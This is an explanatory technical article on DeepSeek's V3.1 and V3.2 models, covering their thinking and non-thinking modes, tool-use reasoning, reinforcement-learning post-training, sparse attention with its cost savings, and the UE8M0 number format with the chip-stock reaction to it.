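# DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2: hybrid reasoning, sparse attention and Chinese chips

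## The four models and their thinking and non-thinking modes

DeepSeek-V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2 are large language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released between August and December 2025. They are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. They build on DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024), which answers questions directly, and R1 (January 2025), which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes R1's training as a mix of large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. From V3.1 on, a single model can either answer directly (non-thinking mode) or reason first (thinking mode).

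A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once, about 128,000 (128K) for these models. All four keep V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. To process a token, the model uses an operation called attention, which weighs the earlier tokens by reading a stored representation of each one, called its key-value entry.

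In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Much of the work on these models went into agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the releases:

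- **V3.1, 21 August 2025.** One model offers a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly.
- **V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025.** This update corrected faults that users had reported: answers that mixed Chinese and English, and occasional stray characters. DeepSeek also tuned it further for coding and search agents.
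- **V3.2-Exp, 29 September 2025.** An experimental model with a cheaper form of attention for long inputs, DeepSeek Sparse Attention.
- **V3.2, 1 December 2025.** The same architecture as V3.2-Exp, with reasoning between tool calls and much more training on agent tasks.

### From V3 to V3.1

According to its model card, DeepSeek made V3.1 by taking the original V3 base model, before any post-training, and training it further on long documents in two phases. The first phase extended the context window to 32K tokens and used 630 billion tokens of text, ten times as many as the same phase for V3. The second extended the window to 128K and used 209 billion, 3.3 times as many as for V3. Each of V3's phases therefore used about 63 billion tokens. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) rounds the V3.1 total to 840 billion.

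The architecture stayed the same, but DeepSeek trained V3.1 with UE8M0, a number format that matters for Chinese chips. It then post-trained the model for tool use and agent tasks. The long-document phases were probably meant to help with these tasks too, since an agent's transcript of calls and results grows quickly.

### How one set of weights serves both modes

A single token in the prompt switches between the modes. Before a question reaches a chat model, software places it in a chat template: a marker for the start of the text, the developer's instructions, a marker for the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. R1 used a pair of tags to mark the start and end of its reasoning. V3.1's template ends the prompt with one of these two tags.

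If the prompt ends with the opening tag, the model reasons, writes the closing tag and then answers. If the prompt ends with the closing tag, the text marks the reasoning as finished, so the model goes straight to the answer. Both modes use the same parameters, but on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek measured scores of 49.8% in non-thinking mode and 88.4% in thinking mode.

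Earlier turns of a conversation look the same in both modes. The template strips out any past reasoning and leaves the closing tag followed by the answer, so a user can switch modes mid-conversation. DeepSeek's app had a button for switching modes, and its API offered the two modes under separate model names.

The model has learned to stop reasoning after a closing tag, but nothing in the design forces it to. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that hybrid models separate the modes only partly, and that reasoning leaks into the direct answers. A better training recipe cut the length of direct answers on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 1,085 to 585, and occurrences of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the direct mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. V3.1 may have had a mild form of this problem. The Decoder's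 *Deepseek’s first hybrid model V3.1 surpasses its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found V3.1's non-thinking mode used slightly more tokens than the March 2025 version of V3. This is weak evidence, because longer answers can have other causes.

A bigger limitation was that V3.1 supported general tool calls only in non-thinking mode, according to its model card. The exception was search, for which DeepSeek designed a special format that works in thinking mode. Developers who wanted V3.1 to edit code or query a database through tool calls therefore couldn't use its thinking mode, and Artificial Analysis expected this to substantially limit the model's use for agents.

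### What V3.1 gained over R1

DeepSeek compared V3.1 with R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, and said that V3.1 reached similar answers faster. *DeepSeek 3.1*, by Willison, cites technology writer Drew Breunig's observation that DeepSeek's charts show the same scores with 25 to 50% fewer tokens on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Artificial Analysis, using a different mix of tests, found that V3.1 used only slightly fewer tokens than R1. Both findings can be true, but the larger reduction comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to present.

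The agent results changed much more. The scores below come from DeepSeek's model cards for V3.1, except those in the last column, which come from its card for Terminus.

| Test | Task | V3.1's mode | R1-0528 | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | thinking | 87.5 | 88.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | thinking | 81.0 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
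| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | thinking | 73.3 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| BrowseComp | hard web searches | thinking | 8.9 | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | hard web searches in Chinese | thinking | 35.7 | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | non-thinking | 44.6 | 66.0 | 68.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | tasks in a command line | non-thinking | 5.7 | 31.3 | 36.7 |

The search rows somewhat overstate V3.1's improvement over R1-0528, because DeepSeek ran R1-0528 through a pre-defined workflow on those tests. The software-repair row is a better comparison. The March 2025 version of V3, which does not reason, scored 45.4 on it, about the same as R1-0528, so reasoning alone had not improved results on that test. V3.1 scored about 20 points higher with its reasoning switched off, and the gain most likely came from the post-training on agent tasks. Terminus scored a few points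 higher than V3.1 on most agent tests but four points lower on Chinese web search.

### Reasoning between tool calls in V3.2

DeepSeek (2025) presented V3.2 as its first model to build thinking directly into tool use. R1's template was an obstacle because it discarded the model's reasoning as soon as another round of messages arrived. This is harmless in a chat, where only the answer matters, but an agent receives a new message after every tool call. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report, explains that a model following R1's template has to reason through the whole problem again at each step.

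V3.2 keeps its reasoning in the context as long as the only new messages are tool results, and discards it when a new user message arrives. The tool calls and their results stay in both cases.

DeepSeek's developer guide *Thinking Mode* includes a conversation in which a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model has one tool that returns the date and another that returns a forecast. The guide now describes the later V4 models, so what follows applies V3.2's rule to the same messages.

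1. The model reasons that it needs the date first and calls the date tool, which returns 19 April 2026.
2. The software sends the model the question, its first piece of reasoning, the call and the result, followed by a fresh opening tag. The model picks up where it left off, works out that tomorrow is 20 April and calls the weather tool. The result is cloudy, 7 to 13 °C.
3. The model now has both pieces of reasoning and both results in front of it, and it writes the forecast.
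4. The user asks about Guangzhou. The software deletes all the reasoning so far and keeps the two calls, the two results and the written answer.

The model loses little at the fourth step, because the date is still in the saved calls. But in a long debugging session, the deleted text might include every explanation the model had ruled out, and those may not be recorded anywhere else.

The rule is implemented in the code that assembles the prompt, not in the model's weights. The version in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, finds the most recent user message and removes the model's reasoning from everything before it. V3.2's thinking mode therefore works badly in some agent frameworks, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. Roo Code and Terminus (a testing framework, unrelated to V3.1-Terminus) send tool results back as user messages,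 so the code deletes the earlier reasoning at every step, as it would under R1's rule. DeepSeek recommends non-thinking mode for such frameworks.

Following that advice sacrifices some performance, and the amount varies by task. In DeepSeek's tests, thinking raised V3.2's score on SWE-bench Verified only from 72.1 to 73.1, but it raised the score on MCP-Mark, which tests how well models use unfamiliar tools, from 26.5 to 38.0.

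Other developers have tested whether keeping earlier reasoning helps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a rival Chinese family of models, compared runs that kept earlier reasoning with runs that removed it before each step. Keeping it helped consistently, most of all in deep search and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026) found gains from keeping it on all seven of its benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls V3.2's practice of deleting reasoning at each new user message wasteful. V4, which has a context window of a million tokens, keeps all reasoning throughout any conversation that involves tools.

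V3.2 had to learn to reason between tool calls before a template could preserve that reasoning. DeepSeek had separate examples of reasoning and tool use, but few that combined them. It therefore instructed the model to call tools during its reasoning, up to 20 times in the published example. The model followed these instructions unreliably, but it succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

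### Specialists first, then one round of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek began V3.2's post-training by training a separate copy of the base model for each of six fields: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The training also covered writing and general question answering. Each specialist model went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training examples in its field. DeepSeek trained the final model on the pooled examples, a procedure known as distillation. DeepSeek reports that the resulting model performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that the next stage of training closed the gap.

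That next stage was a single run of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Training on one kind of task after another tends to make a model forget the earlier ones, and mixing them avoids this. Reasoning and agent tasks were scored by applying fixed rules to the outcome, with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, another model graded each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

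DeepSeek says the post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. It lists too little post-training among the main weaknesses of open models. It attributes V3.2's reasoning scores to the extra computation because the scores rose with the budget over several months. For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but dropped the mixed stage. Instead, V4 generates its own answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists.

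The algorithm for the reinforcement learning was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges an answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. GRPO limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage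 is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, so the method needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

Long runs of this kind can become unstable. For efficiency, DeepSeek has the model write a large batch of answers, then updates the model several times, each time on part of that batch. By the later updates, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, which makes the data "off-policy". The software that generates answers also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, which adds to the difference.

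One of DeepSeek's remedies is to ignore certain bad answers. For each answer with a negative advantage, the algorithm averages log(π_old / π_θ) over the answer's tokens, where π_old is the token's probability when the model wrote it and π_θ is its probability now. If the average exceeds a set threshold, the answer's reward term drops out of the update. Answers with a positive advantage always count. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it is now unlikely to make can mislead the training. The technical report says that this steadied some runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but gives no figures.

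### Synthetic tasks for agents

Reinforcement learning for agents needs tasks with a checkable result, and DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 of them. Most use real tools: 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software repairs drawn from GitHub and 5,908 problems for a code interpreter. The remaining 4,417, about 5%, are entirely synthetic. An agent built the 1,827 environments for these tasks, each with its own data and tools.

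Given a theme such as travel planning, the agent collects data from the internet into a database and writes a set of tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solving program can access the database only through the tools. Once the checker accepts the solution, the agent gradually makes the task harder, adding tools as needed. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which suits GRPO because it requires problems the model can sometimes solve.

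The published example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must stay under 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a valid plan requires searching a very large number of combinations, but it is easy to check a plan against the list of conditions. On a random sample of 50 synthetic tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded on 12% at the first attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 62%, so the tasks were not trivial for the best models of the time.

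DeepSeek also tested whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar environments and tools. It took V3.2 after distillation but before the mixed stage and applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone, in non-thinking mode so that longer reasoning could not explain any gain. Scores rose substantially on three benchmarks whose environments and tools were not used in the training: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which use real software services. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training covered only search and code, showed no such improvement.

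The rise within the single run is good evidence that the synthetic tasks teach something general. The comparison with V3.2-Exp is weaker evidence, because that model also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning. The gains may also be limited to similar tasks, since the trip-planning task and much of τ²-bench both involve looking up records through tools and meeting a list of conditions.

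## How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works and what it saves

Ordinary, or dense, attention takes much more computation as inputs get longer, because each token reads the key-value entries of all the tokens before it. Token 100,000, for example, reads about 100,000 entries. An input of L tokens has about L²/2 pairs of tokens to process, so doubling the length quadruples the work. An input of 131,072 tokens, which fills these models' context window, produces about 8.6 billion pairs, and the model repeats the computation in every layer.

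Most of those pairs have almost no effect on the result. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the only architectural change between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, is designed to identify the useful ones in advance. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token. The model then keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring key-value entries and runs full attention only on those.

### The lightning indexer and the selection

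Attention works by comparing lists of numbers. The current token supplies a query, each earlier token supplies a key, and their dot product (multiply the matching numbers, then add up the results) measures how well they fit. A model makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned queries. The lightning indexer does the same on a smaller scale, with queries and keys of its own. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as:

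Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

- **j** numbers the indexer's heads, and the sum runs over all of them.
- **qₜⱼ** is the query of head j, computed from the current token.
- **kₛ** is the key of the earlier token. All the indexer's heads share this one key, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out.
- **ReLU** replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.
- **wₜⱼ** is the weight of head j. It also comes from the current token, so different tokens can rely on different heads.

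Suppose the indexer has two heads with weights 0.5 and 1, and their dot products for some earlier token are 3 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. Without ReLU the score would be −0.5, because the second head's poor match would outweigh the first head's good one.

Several design choices reduce the computation needed for scoring. The indexer has few heads, stores one key per token and can run in FP8, a family of 8-bit number formats. DeepSeek chose ReLU for its speed. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which turns a token's scores into fractions that add up to 1, so each fraction depends on every score. An index score depends on only one earlier token, and *StreamIndex* (2026) uses this to process the scores in pieces.

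All the heads of the main attention use the same 2,048 key-value entries, so the chip can fetch each entry from memory once and use it for every head. This works because DeepSeek's models store one compact vector per token as its key-value entry, a design called multi-head latent attention (MLA), and DSA runs in a mode where every head reads that same vector. If each head chose its own tokens, the chip would have to fetch a different set for each, and the extra memory traffic could cancel much of the saving. The drawback is that a token useful to only one head may be left out in favor of tokens useful to many.

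### What the selection saves at different lengths

The first 2,048 tokens still attend to everything before them, and each later token attends to exactly 2,048 entries. In an input of 131,072 tokens, the last token therefore attends to 64 times fewer entries than it would with full attention. Over the whole input the reduction is about 32 times, because the early tokens have few entries to attend to even with full attention.

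| Input length (tokens) | Pairs in dense attention | Pairs in DSA's main attention | Reduction, whole input | Reduction, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | none | none |
| 8,192 | 33.6 million | 14.7 million | 2.3× | 4× |
| 32,768 | 537 million | 65 million | 8.3× | 16× |
| 131,072 | 8.59 billion | 266 million | 32× | 64× |

Selection has no benefit for inputs under 2,048 tokens, because every entry is selected. For short prompts, DeepSeek wrote a separate mode that imitates DSA by masking the unselected tokens, which is faster at those lengths.

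The table leaves out the indexer, which still scores all 8.59 billion pairs. Total computation therefore still grows quadratically with input length, though with a much smaller constant factor. Only the main attention scales linearly, although *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes the model's speed as scaling linearly with input length.

GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that also uses DSA, gives a rough idea of how much less work the indexer does per pair of tokens than the main attention. According to *SparDA* (2026), the model's indexer has 32 heads that each compare 128 numbers, so scoring one pair takes 4,096 multiplications. Its main attention has 64 heads. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's report on the preceding model, MLA compares 576 numbers per head when it generates text. That makes 36,864 multiplications per pair, nine times as many as the indexer needs.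 For the last of 131,072 tokens, DSA would cut the multiplications needed for scoring about eightfold, and the indexer would account for almost nine-tenths of the remainder. This rough count leaves out the indexer's lower precision and the work of combining the entries after scoring, both of which favour DSA.

The indexer therefore becomes the bottleneck as inputs grow, and *StreamIndex* starts from this observation. Part of the problem is the memory needed to store the indexer's scores. The vLLM developers found this a challenge when serving many long requests at once, because their software wrote out the whole table of scores before picking the top 2,048.

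DSA doesn't shrink the stored context, because the model has to keep every entry in case a later token selects it. In vLLM's implementation, each token's entry takes 656 bytes per layer, and the indexer's keys take additional space.

### Two stages of training

DeepSeek added DSA to the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus. The new indexer had to learn which tokens matter before the model could rely on it, so in the first stage DeepSeek kept dense attention and trained only the indexer.

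The dense attention supplied the right answers. For each token t, the training program adds up the attention that each earlier token receives across all heads, then scales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives a target distribution pₜ. A softmax turns the indexer's scores into a distribution of the same kind, and the loss measures the gap between the two:

Lᴵ = Σₜ D_KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ)), where D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ pₛ log(pₛ / qₛ)

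D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. It rises sharply when the indexer gives a low probability to a token that dense attention weights heavily, and much less when the indexer gives too high a probability to a useless token. This suits the indexer, whose worst mistake is to leave out an important token. This stage took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences, each 128K tokens long, or 2.1 billion tokens in all.

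In the second stage, DeepSeek turned on token selection and trained all the parameters for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, or 943.7 billion tokens, more than it had used to extend V3.1's context window. It trained the main model only on the usual next-token prediction loss and the indexer only on the KL loss, now computed over the 2,048 selected tokens. It also blocked the training signal from passing between the two.

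The indexer needs its own loss because each token is either selected or not. A slight change to one score usually leaves the same 2,048 tokens selected, so the model's prediction stays the same and the prediction loss can't show which way to move the score. The KL loss responds to every small change. Keeping the KL loss from updating the main model probably also protects that model, which might otherwise learn attention patterns that are easy to imitate but worse for predicting text. In the second stage, the KL loss covers only selected tokens, so it can't directly correct the indexer for leaving one out.

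Zhipu's experiments show why the second stage matters. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests at controlled lengths, its small model GLM-4.7-Flash scored 79.21 at 128K tokens with dense attention. When Zhipu trained the indexer but left the main model unchanged, the score fell to 71.35. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the score was 0.35 points below the dense-attention result. For the larger GLM-5, Zhipu used 20 billion tokens in this stage and judged that enough to match dense attention. DeepSeek's 943.7 billion may therefore have been far more than the adaptation required.

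### Quality compared with V3.1-Terminus

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp mainly to test whether sparse attention harms the model. It matched the training setup to V3.1-Terminus's and published both models' scores, shown below, in the V3.2-Exp model card. The first eight tests used thinking mode without tools, and the last six were agent tests with tools.

| Test | Task | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
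|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | harder competition mathematics | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
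| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
| BrowseComp | hard web searches | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | hard web searches in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | the same in several programming languages | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
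| Terminal-Bench | tasks in a command line | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |

Seven scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same, so there is no sign of a general decline, but the drops are concentrated in the tests without tools. The largest drop, 2.5 points on HMMT, means little because it is less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The drop on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to attribute to chance because that test has more than 2,000 questions.

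These tests exercise the token selection even though most of the questions are short, because the model's own reasoning counts as context. The final V3.2 generates about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, and by the end of such an answer each new token attends to only about an eighth of the tokens before it.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because V3.2-Exp trained on 943.7 billion more tokens than V3.1-Terminus, and the extra training could have hidden some damage from sparse attention. A cleaner test would give the dense model the same extra training. Each model also went through its own reinforcement learning, so small differences between them may not come from the change in attention.

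Evidence from outside DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the two models had closely matched ratings on 10 November 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, though it doesn't give the numbers. But everyday chat is a weak test of long-context attention, since many conversations probably run to only a few thousand tokens.

AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis's benchmark for reasoning over long documents, is more relevant. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on it than V3.1-Terminus in thinking mode. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, lists V3.2-Exp's score as 69.0%.

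DeepSeek reports that V3.2-Exp consistently did better than V3.1-Terminus on Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about long stories. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists scores of 83% for V3.2-Exp and 53% for the DeepSeek model of 21 August 2025, the original V3.1. A 30-point gap is too large to credit to sparse attention. The page doesn't give the settings, so one model may have run in thinking mode and the other not.

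Selection should cause the most trouble when an answer depends on many parts of the input at once, as in counting every error in a long log or reconciling hundreds of records. Tests that hide a few facts in a long text are easier because those facts fit easily within 2,048 entries. Zhipu's comparison of base models at 128K tokens fits this pattern. DSA matched or beat dense attention at finding hidden facts and gained 6.3 points on SQuAD, a reading test, but lost 3.3 points on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one document. This is a single result, and the model can partly compensate by gathering information over several layers. Still, the result makes Zhipu's description of DSA as "lossless by construction" too strong, since each token does not attend to most entries even though the model keeps them all in memory.

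Bugs in the indexer's code can also reduce quality without causing an obvious failure. On 17 November 2025, seven weeks after releasing V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek disclosed that its demonstration code had arranged the indexer's position information incorrectly, which could have degraded the model's performance. Tests run with that code may therefore have understated the model's quality.

### Measured costs and the price cut

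DeepSeek estimated its costs by benchmarking its live service on Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The results are curves that show how the cost of processing a token depends on its position in the sequence. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* reads approximate values from them:

| Position in the sequence | V3.1-Terminus, per million tokens | V3.2-Exp, per million tokens | Reduction |
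|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | $0.60 | $0.10 | about 6× |
| 128K | $2.30 | $0.30 | nearly 8× |

These reductions are much smaller than the 16× and 64× in the earlier table because the indexer adds work and the rest of the model needs as much computation as before. They apply only to tokens at those positions, so the saving on a whole document is smaller. For long sequences in general, Zhipu reports a more modest benefit, with 1.5 to 2 times less attention computation and about half the GPU cost at 128K tokens.

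On the day of the release, DeepSeek (2025) cut its API prices by more than 50%. The new prices per million tokens were $0.28 for input, $0.028 for cached input, and $0.42 for output. DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus available until 15 October so that developers could compare it with the new model.

The price cut is weaker evidence of efficiency than the cost curves. The new prices applied to requests of any length, including short ones on which DSA saves nothing, and a company can lower prices for commercial reasons. The curves also come from DeepSeek, but they are based on measured hardware use.

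### Later versions of the mechanism

Zhipu adopted DSA for GLM-5 in February 2026. It had also tested kinds of attention that use less compute on a smaller model. Alternating full-attention layers with layers limited to nearby tokens lowered the model's RULER score at 128K by 30 points. Choosing more carefully which layers to limit reduced the loss to 5.7 points. Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 reduces the indexer's computation by sharing one indexer across every four sparse-attention layers, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

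DeepSeek's next models had to handle a million tokens, a length at which DSA's indexer computation and the memory for its stored entries both become serious burdens. V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, reduces both through compression. In some layers, it merges the key-value entries of every four tokens into one and runs DSA on the merged entries, so the indexer has a quarter as many to score. The indexer also works in a 4-bit format. *StreamIndex* gives the number of selected entries as 512 or 1,024, which represent roughly 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Other layers compress far more heavily and skip the selection. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed.

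*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its key-value storage, while the smaller V4-Flash uses 10% and 7%. These figures compare whole models, which also differ in other ways. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, notes that the merged entries lose some of the detail of individual tokens.

V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, compresses much less. Its layers merge tokens in pairs or not at all, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The model saves memory mainly by sharing stored entries between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts long-range context storage at 890 bytes per token for the whole model, whereas V3.2 needs 656 bytes per token in every layer.

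Only eight of the 40 layers run an indexer, and most of the others reuse the latest selection, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). Halfway through the network, one indexer scores every earlier position and picks the 2,048 most promising blocks of eight positions. Later indexers search only those 16,384 positions, however long the input is. The earlier indexers still scan every position, so the computation per generated token grows with context length, but it rises by only a quarter between 4K and a million tokens.

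DeepSeek also dropped the dense warm-up and trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64K tokens. This model therefore never had a dense version for the indexer to match.

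## The UE8M0 number format and support for Chinese chips

On the day it released V3.1, DeepSeek wrote that the model's number format, UE8M0, was meant for an upcoming generation of Chinese chips, and shares in Chinese chipmakers jumped. Less than six weeks later, Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon announced day-zero support for V3.2-Exp, meaning they had software that could run the model on the day it was released.

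In 2025, the UE8M0 format had little connection to the software for running DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. The published guides for running V3.2-Exp on Huawei's Ascend chips use weights that developers converted to other formats.

### How block scaling works

A model consists of billions of numbers (its weights) and computes many more as it runs (its activations). Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed and the amount of data moved between memory and processor, but 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. E4M3, a variant of the 8-bit format FP8, uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. The largest number it can represent is 448, and the smallest positive number is about 0.002.

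Block scaling fits other numbers into that range. Software splits the numbers into blocks, finds the largest value in each block and picks a scale that brings that value down to 448 or less. It divides every number in the block by the scale and stores the results in FP8, along with one copy of the scale. Multiplying by the scale recovers the original numbers, apart from rounding error.

UE8M0 is the format of a block's scale, while the numbers in the block stay in ordinary FP8. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits, so the format can hold only powers of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. Wallstreetcn's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* (2025) lists the belief that UE8M0 is a third kind of FP8 as a common misconception.

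If the largest value in a block is 1,000, the exact scale is 1,000 / 448, or about 2.23, which lies between two powers of two, 2 and 4.

| Scale | 1,000 divided by the scale | Stored in E4M3 as | Recovered value | Smallest non-zero value the block can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 (exact) | 448 | 448 | 1,000 | 0.0044 |
| 4 (rounded up) | 250 | 256 | 1,024 | 0.0078 |
| 2 (rounded down) | 500 | 448 (the maximum) | 896 | 0.0039 |

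Rounding up to 4 leaves the FP8 numbers above 256 unused in this block and makes its smallest values more likely to become zero. The lost range is always less than one doubling, out of the nearly 18 doublings that E4M3 spans. Precision hardly changes, because floating-point numbers are spaced in proportion to their size.

Rounding down is worse because it cuts off the largest values. The format comes from an open standard, *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), whose basic method rounds down, giving a scale of 2 in this example. Mishra, Stosic and Layton tested that method at Nvidia on an 843-million-parameter model (*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, 2025). Training either broke down or did worse than in 16-bit numbers. When they rounded up instead, the results matched 16-bit training, and they then trained an 8-billion-parameter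 model on 15 trillion tokens without losing accuracy. vLLM's code for DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library, DeepGEMM, also rounds up.

Powers of two are cheap for a chip because a floating-point number already contains one. To multiply by 4, the circuit adds 2 to the exponent, whereas multiplying by 2.23 takes a full multiplier. The scales also stay out of most of the work. For the dot product of two blocks, A and B, the standard gives:

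C = X_A · X_B · Σᵢ AᵢBᵢ

X_A and X_B are the two scales. The chip multiplies and adds the FP8 numbers, then applies the scales once. If the scales are 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ, their product is 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so the chip can multiply them by adding the whole numbers a and b.

### What changed from V3

The original V3 already used FP8 with block scaling. Mishra and colleagues write that some of its data had one scale for each run of 128 numbers, other data had one for each 128-by-128 square, and software applied the scales. Those scales were ordinary 32-bit numbers, so V3 could use a scale of 2.23 in the example above. V3.1 restricts them to powers of two.

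The Microscaling standard uses blocks of 32 numbers, smaller than V3's. If the scale is a power of two, software can treat a run of 128 numbers as four blocks of 32 and give each a copy of the scale, without changing the stored numbers. It would have to round every number again if the scale were 2.23. DeepSeek says in V3.1's model card that it uses UE8M0 for compatibility with microscaling data formats, and this is probably what that means in practice.

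Older chips can still run the model, but without the savings from UE8M0. DeepGEMM requires 32-bit scales on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and UE8M0 scales on the newer Blackwell generation. A 32-bit number can represent every power of two that V3.1 needs as a scale, so Hopper chips compute correct results.

### DeepSeek's comment and the rise in chip shares

DeepSeek announced V3.1 on the Chinese social network WeChat on 21 August 2025. In a pinned comment below the post, it said the UE8M0 format was "designed for the next-generation domestically-produced chips that are about to be released", as translated in Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025). The comment did not name any chip or company.

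Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reports that shares in the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon rose by the exchange's daily limit in reaction to DeepSeek's comment, Cambricon's to a record. Shares in the manufacturer SMIC gained 14%. Cao reports in *DeepSeek’s V3.1 model emerges as ‘key pillar’ for China’s chip self-sufficiency* that the broker Haitong Securities called the format a key pillar of an independent Chinese AI industry. Trivium China thought the markets had misunderstood the comment.

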